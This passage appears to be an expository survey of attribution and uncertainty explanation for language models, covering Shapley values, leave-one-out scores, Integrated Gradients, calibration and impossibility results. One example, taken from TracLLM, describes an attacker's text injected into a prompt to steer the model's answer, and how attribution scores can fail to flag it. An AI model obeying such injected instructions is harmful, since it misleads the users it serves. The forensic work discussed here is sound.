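# Explaining language model predictions at the level of sentences and passages, and explaining their uncertainty

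## What is being explained, and in what units

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, a document or half a sentence, it calculates what is likely to come next, and with suitable training the continuation can be an answer, a summary or a verdict on whether a claim is true. The calculation uses billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model gave one answer rather than another. Explanation methods try to find out why. The most common kind scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Others work with larger pieces of text, such as sentences, whole passages, relations between passages or steps of written reasoning, and some explain the model's uncertainty. All of these methods can produce explanations that sound right but don't reflect what the model did.

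### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens is byte-pair encoding, which finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models*. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab". Replacing "ab" with "d" gives "dcddc", where the most common pair is "dc". Replacing "dc" with "e" gives "ede", which has three symbols instead of the original eight. On real text, this produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Common words are mostly single tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces.

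At every step the model turns the text so far into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, the next-token distribution. A selection rule picks one token and appends it, and the calculation starts again. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Because no token's probability exceeds 1, multiplying these probabilities together tends to give longer answers lower scores. A one-token answer with probability 0.6 scores higher than a six-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. Length alone can therefore make short answers look less uncertain than long ones, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out. Where the candidate answers are category labels of different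 lengths, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that raw probabilities favored the shorter labels more than threefold, often with near certainty. The usual fix is length normalization, a heuristic that averages the log-probability per token. Converted back to probabilities, the six-token answer then scores 0.9 and the one-token answer 0.6. Length normalization doesn't address a second problem, which is that different wordings of the same answer each have their own probability. For example, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

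### A claim and two passages that disagree

Fact-checking provides a small example. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) give a model a claim and two pieces of evidence and ask it for one of three labels: SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NEUTRAL. The following example is invented but has the same format.

- Claim: Green tea lowers blood pressure.
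- Passage 1: In a trial of 120 adults, blood pressure fell in those who drank green tea and stayed the same in those who drank water.
- Passage 2: In a trial of 300 adults, blood pressure showed no difference between those who drank green tea and those who drank water.

Suppose the model assigns 0.5 to SUPPORTS, 0.4 to REFUTES and 0.1 to NEUTRAL. Its verdict is SUPPORTS, by a small margin.

A word-scoring method might reasonably pick out "lowers", "fell", "no" and "difference". If the second passage instead read "In a trial of 300 adults, green tea brought blood pressure down, with no difference between men and women", the same four words could top the list, although the passages would now agree and the model ought to be close to certain. The two versions differ in what "no difference" refers to, which a list of words can't show. Signed scores help somewhat, because a reader can guess at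 a conflict when words push toward opposite labels, but they don't show which statements conflict with each other.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes a similar point with a real claim about the Rodney King riots. Single tokens such as "Rodney", "California" and "USA" do not show that a phrase in the claim corresponds to a phrase in the evidence. Pairs of tokens, such as "USA" and "California", show this correspondence only in fragments. Pairs of spans (continuous stretches of tokens) are easier to follow, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

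### Long outputs and long units

Researchers use "multi-token" in two senses. It can mean that the output being explained is many tokens long, or that the pieces of text used to explain it are.

Every token a model writes becomes part of its own input, so a long output raises the question of what to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model produced "noir" at that step largely because it had already written "Le chien est", but the meaning of "noir" came from "black". One can also explain the whole French sentence, in which case the quantity to explain is the summed log-probability of all its tokens, and only the prompt is eligible for credit.

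Nguyen measured the size of the effect on 120 factual questions with one small open model. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the model's own output received 29% of it and the user's question 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such scores as an explanation of how the prompt affected the output. For instance, someone debugging a summary that contains an invented fact would see most of the credit on the summary's own preceding words and might wrongly rule out the source document as the cause.

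Explaining even a single token requires an alternative to compare it with. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue "Can you stop the dog from", and it produced "barking". Ordinary importance scores are concentrated mostly on "from", which explains the "-ing" and little else. Comparing "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", while comparing it with "walking" highlights "stop". In the green tea case, the answer to "why SUPPORTS instead of REFUTES?" depends on the conflict between the trials, while the answer to "why SUPPORTS instead of NEUTRAL?" depends on whether the trials bear on the claim at all.

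The choice of units for an explanation is separate from the choice of what to explain. The green tea verdict is a single label, but the natural units for explaining it are two passages. A method can also score single words for their effect on a page-long summary.

### Three forms of explanation

A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered most. The simplest form is a list of attribution scores (a₁, …, aₙ), one per input token. The span version that Sun describes is a set of triples (s, t, w), where s and t are spans from different parts of the input and w is the estimated importance of the two together. For the green tea verdict, the triple with the largest w might join "blood pressure fell" in passage 1 to "showed no difference" in passage 2. Methods get such scores by deleting text and measuring the change in output, following gradients back to the input, using the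 model's attention weights, or computing Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts.

A written explanation is free text in which the model gives reasons for its answer, for example, "The evidence leans toward the claim, because one trial found a fall in blood pressure, but a larger trial found none." It can include points that are not in the input, such as the general principle that larger trials deserve more weight.

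A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Before giving its label here, the model might write, "The claim is about green tea and blood pressure. The first trial reports a fall. The second reports no difference. The second is larger, but the first result is clear. I lean toward SUPPORTS."

Order separates the last two in most systems. If the model answers first, it draws its explanation z from P(z | x, y), with the answer y already fixed, so the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. With a trace r, the model draws the answer from P(y | x, r), so the trace is part of the text from which it computes the answer. That makes influence possible. Whether the model used the trace, and used it in the way the words suggest, is an empirical matter. (Some systems also write a short explanation first and answer from it, and the same caution applies to them.)

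### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. As an example of plausibility without guaranteed faithfulness, they describe a system whose explanations come from a separate component trained on example explanations. The component learns to produce text that resembles those examples, but its training doesn't require the text to reflect how the system produced its output.

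A language model that explains its own verdict has only a partial advantage. The same network produces the verdict and the explanation, but the explanation is still a likely continuation of the text, which after "SUPPORTS, because" is whatever reason people usually give at that point. If the model leaned toward SUPPORTS merely because the supporting passage came first, it could still write the fluent sentence about the two trials, and a reader would have no grounds to object, since the sentence is true of the passages.

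This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgment kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have no relation to the model's reasoning. In a legal setting, however, a judge who mistakes a persuasive explanation of a reoffending prediction for its real basis may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

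Tests of faithfulness must rely on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. No method fully satisfies these assumptions, and a critic can always find a counterexample, so they argue for evaluating how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. That seems right, but it requires a scale for measuring faithfulness, and Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

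### Measuring how unsure the model is

The narrowness of the green tea verdict deserves an explanation as much as the verdict does. Predictive entropy puts the spread of the probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x), summed over the labels y

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For three labels with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the terms −p ln p are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, which add up to about 0.94 nats. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.39 nats. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and its maximum for three labels is ln 3, about 1.10 nats.

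Entropy also shows how the independence assumption fails. Suppose that with no evidence the model gives NEUTRAL 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, for an entropy of 0.64. With passage 1 alone it gives SUPPORTS 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, and with passage 2 alone it gives REFUTES 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Adding passage 2 when there is no other evidence lowers the entropy from 0.64 to 0.39, but adding it when passage 1 is already there raises the entropy from 0.39 to 0.94. No single score for passage 2 can describe both effects, because the increase comes from combining the two passages.

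The entropy also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. If the probabilities of REFUTES and NEUTRAL were swapped, the entropy would still be 0.94, but the likely cause would be thin evidence instead of a contradiction. Sun and colleagues raise the same complaint about a model's stated confidence, because neither "I am 73% confident" nor "I'm not sure" shows a fact-checker which passages conflict.

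Reasoning traces make a label's probability harder to measure. The model may put nearly all its probability on one label after one trace, and on a different label after another trace from the same prompt. The overall probability of label y given prompt x is an average over traces r, P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(y | x, r), and a single trace gives a poor estimate of it. Estimating it requires repeated sampling, as does estimating semantic entropy, which is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing.

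### Calibration

Entropy describes the model's probabilities, which may be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. A model that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right has an error of 0.2.

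Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are well calibrated on short answers if one samples many answers and groups them by meaning. Further training to follow instructions and the use of reasoning traces both tend to break this calibration. They propose that calibration depends on the model being able to predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to reach each answer, which it often cannot do when a reasoning trace comes first. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that later training raised calibration error on factual questions from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and by nearly as much in another model.

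Stated confidence is no more reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 four-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between stated probability and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Five models did worse than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%. The headline finding, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, has weaker support because it compares Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, and both scored 0.103.

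An explanation of a model's confidence can be faithful even when the model is badly calibrated. If the evidence warrants 90% confidence and the model gives 50%, the explanation should account for the 50%.

### Ambiguous inputs and missing knowledge

The same uncertainty of 0.94 nats can have two different causes. If the claim were "Tea lowers blood pressure", and passage 1 were about green tea and passage 2 about black tea, the input would be ambiguous. This is input-induced uncertainty, and it goes away once somebody specifies the tea. If instead the claim stayed the same and both passages reported a clear fall in blood pressure from sencha, nothing in the text would be ambiguous, but a model that has not learned that sencha is a green tea may be uncertain because it lacks that fact.

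*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) recommends asking the user when the input is ambiguous, and looking the matter up or declining to answer when knowledge is missing. No remedy is needed when a request has many good answers, such as naming a desert animal. The model looks unsure because the probability spreads over those answers, but any of them would do. Across 16 uncertainty scores and five models, such questions raised the scores, while ambiguous ones lowered them. The second result is more worrying because the models looked surer when they should have asked the user.

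Statisticians have an older pair of terms, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible uncertainty from randomness in the data, including ambiguous inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. These definitions fit language loosely, because asking the user one question can remove an ambiguity that they class as irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) questions whether the distinction is fixed. It gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to an onlooker but predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state, so the classification depends on how one models the situation.

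The original green tea example is hard to classify for that reason. Its wording is clear enough, but a careful reader with only those two passages would also hesitate, so the uncertainty seems to come from the input. Yet a third, much larger trial might settle the question, which makes the uncertainty look like missing knowledge. Sun and colleagues treat conflicting evidence as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside insufficient evidence, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts between the passages and what the model learned in training. Their division is probably more useful to a fact-checker, since each source calls for a different next step.

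## Formal results on attributing whole passages

No single score could describe the effect of the second green tea passage, because that effect depended on whether the first passage was there. Scores that explain an answer have the same problem, and their definitions are simple enough that we can work out exactly what each kind leaves out.

### Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and interactions

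Let N be the set of n sentences in a prompt. For a fixed answer, let v(S) be the probability that the model gives that answer when its input contains only the sentences in S.

A leave-one-out score is the drop in that probability when one sentence is missing:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

According to *AttriBoT* (2024), which uses log-probabilities instead of probabilities, attribution takes one run of the model for the full text plus one for each sentence. The runs are short because the model only has to score an existing answer.

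For a Shapley value, one starts from an empty prompt, adds the sentences one at a time in some order, and notes how much the probability rises when sentence i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all orders:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that lack i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in S come before i.

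An interaction belongs to a pair of sentences:

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction between passages A and B is zero when A adds the same amount with or without B, negative when the two duplicate each other, and positive when each needs the other. Some papers use a different sign convention. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which measures overlap between document search systems, gives redundancy a positive sign.

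### Different cases with the same Shapley values

Suppose the answer has probability 0.1 when neither of two sentences is present and 0.9 when both are. These values don't determine its probability when only one sentence is present, and the table gives three possibilities.

| | Either suffices | Both needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v(A) and v(B) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
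| v(A and B) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which either of two texts is enough to produce the answer. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in the prompt gives the date, and another is an attacker's instruction to output the same date. Removing either text changes little, so both get leave-one-out scores near zero, as an irrelevant text would, and an investigator who relied on these scores could wrongly clear the attacker's text. In a second example, both sentences are needed. The user asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller, and the prompt says that Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie. The leave-one-out scores identify both sentences, but they add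 up to 1.6 when the total change is 0.8.

The sentence added first gets the whole 0.8 if either sentence suffices, and the sentence added second gets it if both are necessary. Each sentence comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its Shapley value, which is the average over the orders, is 0.4 in both cases.

Other methods with the same basic properties can't distinguish the three columns either. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) restates the four axioms that single out the Shapley value. Two of them are efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total change, and symmetry, which requires equal scores for texts that contribute equally to every combination. In all three columns the total is 0.8 and the sentences are interchangeable, so any method that satisfies these two axioms must give each sentence 0.4. *Feature Attribution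 from First Principles* (2025) proves a related result, that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

The scores also shrink as the group grows. In a group of ten sentences, each has a Shapley value of 0.08, whether any one of them suffices or the model needs all ten. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, recommend Shapley values because leave-one-out scores for duplicated sentences collapse to near zero. That is an advantage, but ten copies of a decisive sentence can still each rank below a single sentence of minor importance. *Fair Document Valuation* treats the low scores as a benefit, since its aim is to pay authors less for repeating each other, but they are less useful to someone who wants to know where an answer came from. Duplication is common because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator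 Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out.

Wang and colleagues try to prevent this dilution by averaging only the largest rises, for instance the top 20%. In the two-sentence cases, each sentence gets 0.8 whether either one is enough or the model needs both, so the scores still don't distinguish the two cases. Important sentences stand out more, but the scores no longer add up to the total.

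The interaction does separate them. With two sentences, the leave-one-out score minus the Shapley value is always half the interaction (−0.4, +0.4 and 0 in the table), so the interaction can be calculated from those two scores. Researchers compute Shapley values of uncertainty with the same formulas, using entropy in place of v. For the green tea passages, each Shapley value is only 0.15 nats, while the interaction is about 0.8 nats.

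When a prompt has more than two sentences, the interaction between any two depends on which other sentences are present. If a prompt contains three copies of a decisive sentence, removing any two of them changes nothing, so the interaction between each pair of copies is zero in the full prompt. Their redundancy shows up only in prompts that lack the third copy.

### The cost of exact values

Exact Shapley values need v for every subset of sentences, which means 2ⁿ runs: 1,024 for ten sentences and about a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to sample M random orders. If v lies between 0 and B, Chen and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

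B √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M)

of the true value, plus a term for any error in v itself. They use 50 orders for about ten sentences. At 95% confidence and with B = 1, that guarantees an error of no more than 0.49, which is larger than any Shapley value in the table. Guaranteeing 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders, or 48,000 runs, so for ten sentences the exact calculation is cheaper. The bound is a worst case, and typical errors are probably much smaller. ContextCite and MExGen, for example, work with far fewer runs than the exact calculation needs.

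Chen and colleagues train a small network to estimate v instead of running the language model. They train it to rank sentences higher if human annotators marked them as supporting the answer. This makes sense for choosing what to put in a prompt, but the scores may reflect what people found relevant rather than what the language model used.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients fades the text in gradually instead of removing it. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method starts from a baseline x′, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real embeddings x, and accumulates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output f changes as each number changes:

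IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Adding up the scores of a sentence's tokens gives a score for the sentence. For sufficiently smooth models, all the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness, or efficiency in the case of Shapley values.

Completeness has the same drawback for Integrated Gradients. Let a and b range from 0, where a sentence is absent, to 1, where it is fully present. If the model needs both sentences, the probability could be 0.1 + 0.8ab, and if either suffices, 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab). When a and b both equal α, the slope in a is 0.8α in the first case and 0.8(1 − α) in the second. Both slopes average 0.4 as α goes from 0 to 1, so Integrated Gradients gives each sentence 0.4 in both cases. The plain gradient at the real input, where a = b = 1, is 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

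All of these methods need a definition of absent text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep a token's position and average over all possible replacements, weighted by their probability in context. Deleting a sentence is simpler but can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may arise only because the methods measure different things.

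### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen proposes that every set of attribution scores should come with a statement of the question it answers, the Attribution Contract. It has five elements:

- the score, meaning the quantity to divide up, such as a probability or a log-probability;
- what the method holds fixed;
- the output to explain;
- the generation process, such as writing from left to right;
- the features eligible to receive credit.

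Text that the method holds fixed stays in the model's input unchanged. Three contracts are possible for the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". All three use log-probability as the score and left-to-right writing as the process.

| Question | Output | Held fixed | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict this token? | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
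| Which prompt words account for this token, given the French so far? | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Which prompt words account for the translation? | "Le chien est noir" | the whole translation | the prompt |

The self-attribution fallacy means computing scores under the first contract but interpreting them as if they came from the second. For the summary with an invented fact, scores under the first contract would lead a developer to change how the model generates text, while scores under the second could help the developer find a faulty passage in the source document.

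Nguyen tested how much the choice matters with Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, the small open model that answered the 120 factual questions. Under the first contract, formatting tokens received the largest share of the credit, 36%. These were mostly the marker at the start of the text, which tends to receive credit despite having no content. Another 10% went to the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question). Making the generated text ineligible for credit also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and on average the two top fives shared just over half of their tokens.

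Changing only the score also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. Nguyen compared the token's probability, its log-probability and its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The rank correlations between the resulting attributions ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. A higher probability always means a higher log-probability, so leave-one-out attribution would rank sentences the same way with either. Methods that average over many partial inputs can rank them differently, because taking logarithms gives more weight to changes that happen while the probability is low.

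Whether two sentences interact can depend on the score used. Suppose an answer has probability 0.1 with neither sentence in the context, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The interaction in probability is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which means the sentences reinforce each other on that score. The interaction is zero in log-probability, because each sentence triples the probability whether or not the other is there.

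A faithfulness test must also follow the contract. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the eligible features, leave the fixed ones alone, and measure the change in the contract's score. For a long output, this means rescoring the original text, because having the model write a new one would test something different.

### The impossibility theorem

The contract makes the question explicit, but the scores may still not be enough to answer it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for a large class of methods and a common kind of question about how the output would change if one feature changed somewhat.

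The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here means the scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline distribution. Linearity means if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients (under smoothness conditions) and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

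The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline puts some weight outside that neighborhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behavior near the actual input with linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption for most behaviors of interest.

Now suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that raising a feature raises the output or that it lowers it, and sees only the attribution scores. The theorem limits how reliable any decision rule can be:

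specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

A single feature illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of approval, against 0.1 at a baseline income of zero. Completeness requires income's score to equal the difference, 0.8, whether the model's output is rising, flat, or falling as income increases past the applicant's actual income. With many features, the proof adds up such curves and adjusts each one far from the actual input until its score reaches the desired value, leaving the behavior near the input unchanged.

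This rules out two common readings of a score. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that used the second reading to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so scores could still be informative for the models that training produces. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing for almost all of them. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

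The theorem doesn't cover sentences that are either present or absent, because it needs features with more than a few possible values. But as the two-sentence table shows, a user who sees Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.4 still can't tell whether deleting a sentence would lower the answer's probability by 0.8 or leave it unchanged. For embeddings, using larger units doesn't help, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend the proof to groups of features.

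Their remedy is to test the model directly on changed inputs. In one example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether small changes to ten features matter, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Testing a sentence takes far fewer evaluations, since a single run with the sentence deleted shows the effect of deleting it.

### Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model

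Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients doesn't satisfy the theorem's completeness condition on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. As the embeddings fade in, the router switches between subnetworks and the output jumps, but the jumps contribute no gradient. If the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9 came in one jump, Integrated Gradients would give every sentence a score of zero.

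When Nguyen divided the path into 20 steps, the median discrepancy over 60 questions was 56% of the change in output. It rose to 121% with 50 steps and fell to 47% with 200. For a smooth function, it should shrink steadily toward zero as the number of steps grows. When Nguyen kept the router's choices fixed at those for the real input, the discrepancy fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot runs.

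The impossibility theorem applies only to complete methods, so it doesn't cover the incomplete Integrated Gradients scores on this model. Those scores may still be unreliable. Their incompleteness also makes the reordering of prompt tokens harder to interpret, because some of it may come from numerical error instead of a real difference between the questions.

The scores did carry some information. Deleting tokens from the highest score down hurt the prediction more than deleting them in random order on 91% of the targets, and adding them back in order of score worked better than a random order on 78%, though a random order is easy to beat. Rankings with a larger completeness error did only slightly worse (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22), so completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful.

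### Several explanations for the same computation

A well-specified question can have several equally good answers. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe an explanation as a simplified model that predicts how the original model would respond to a chosen set of queries. An explanation task is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation predicts those responses best.

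Their smallest example is the "either suffices" case inside a network. Two internal units each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that keeps only the first unit, only the second, or both reproduces the output perfectly. The two single-unit explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them, but intervening on the units rules out both. If the first unit is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with only the second unit predicts 0. Forcing the second unit to 1 likewise rules out the explanation with only the first.

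In larger networks the number of candidates grows quickly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched it for all circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its output on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently read as logical operations in about 536 ways. When they widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of such readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number but didn't reduce it to one. These are toy networks, and the authors say language models may differ, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale to show why.

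Retraining adds another source of ambiguity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can rely on either of two such features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from model to model or leave the pair unranked. The result applies to rankings meant to hold across models, so a single fixed model may still have a faithful ranking.

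When attributing a prediction to sentences, each query runs the model on a subset of them. A probability of 0.1 with neither of two sentences and 0.9 with both is compatible with every column of the table, and two more runs, one with each sentence alone, show which column applies. Testing every subset of 20 sentences takes about a million runs, but 211 are enough if we assume that sentences interact only in pairs. Even the million runs would establish only which texts lead to which answers, because many different internal computations could produce the same results.

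### What is left to experiment

A proof can establish how many runs the pairwise assumption saves, but not whether the assumption holds for real prompts. If interactions are mostly small, leave-one-out scores nearly match Shapley values, so leave-one-out is good enough and needs fewer runs. But pairwise interactions will miss much of the combined effect if relevant sentences usually act in groups of three or four, as they might in a prompt full of news reports about one event.

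The proofs also take v as given. A model was probably trained on few documents with every second sentence missing, so its output on such a prompt may depend on how it handles broken text as much as on the missing content. Only experiments can show whether deletion, replacement or rewording best approximates "the same prompt without this information".

Nguyen's deletion tests are a start, but they cover only one attribution method, use answers of at most 16 tokens, and delete tokens instead of sentences.

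## Experiments that remove sentences from the input

Early evidence for scoring sentences instead of tokens comes from text classifiers, which only have to choose a label. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared sentence scores with token scores on film reviews (positive or negative), medical abstracts (one of five conditions) and Wikipedia articles (promotional or neutral). The study used four models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and calculated most of the scores with SHAP.

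### Two randomization tests

For the different initializations test, Zafar and colleagues trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting weights. The two copies make nearly the same predictions, so a robust method should explain them in nearly the same way. For the untrained model test, they compared a trained classifier with a copy whose final layers had random weights. The copy has not learned the task, so its explanations should differ from the trained classifier's. In both tests, they measured the overlap between the top 25% of units in each explanation by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either.

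With BERT on film reviews, the two trained copies had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of cases and never had the same top tokens. The trained and untrained models shared no top sentences in 49% of cases and no top tokens in only 8%. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, sentence scores did better than token scores on the first test in 8 and on the second in 10. On the Wikipedia articles, however, token scores were more stable on the first test for all four models. With Integrated Gradients, sentence scores usually did better on the first test but worse on the second.

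Some of the advantage comes from having fewer units. Two random picks of 3 sentences from a 12-sentence review have nothing in common 38% of the time, while two random picks of 60 tokens from 240 almost always overlap, so the 49% is less impressive than it looks. Chance doesn't explain the 53%, since two random picks of 3 sentences are identical only once in 220 tries, but exact agreement is much harder with 60 tokens than with 3 sentences. The first test also assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. If one copy learned to rely on "dull" and the other on "boring", a faithful method should give the two copies different scores.

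A third comparison avoids that assumption because it uses a single model. SHAP samples random subsets of the input, so its scores vary from run to run. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on the same text. When they deleted whole sentences, the top sentences overlapped across runs more than the top tokens did in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 67 percentage points. When they instead calculated sentence scores by adding up token scores, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores.

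### Testing scores by deletion

Stable scores can still be wrong. The usual tests of faithfulness delete text according to the scores and measure what happens to the answer. Let H be the set of highlighted sentences, and let v be the probability of the answer, as before:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without H)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(H)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the answer becomes unlikely without it, and low sufficiency, because the answer stays likely with the highlighted text alone. Suppose a highlight marks one of two sentences, and the answer's probability is 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with both. If either sentence is enough, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0. If the model needs both sentences, both measures are 0.8. A highlight that correctly marks one of two duplicate sentences would therefore score badly on comprehensiveness, and its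 good sufficiency score would not show that a duplicate exists.

Deletion and insertion curves extend these measures to a full ranking of sentences. A deletion curve plots the answer's probability as one removes sentences, highest score first. An insertion curve plots it as one adds them to an empty prompt in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the insertion curve rises quickly. The area under each curve summarizes it as one number. For deletion, some papers plot the remaining probability, where a small area is good, and others plot the drop in probability, where a large area is good.

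The areas are hard to compare across models. Suppose that the best possible deletion order gives an average drop of 0.7 for one model but only 0.3 for another, which draws on many overlapping sentences. A score of 0.28 is nearly perfect for the second model and poor for the first. Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, correct for this by rescaling:

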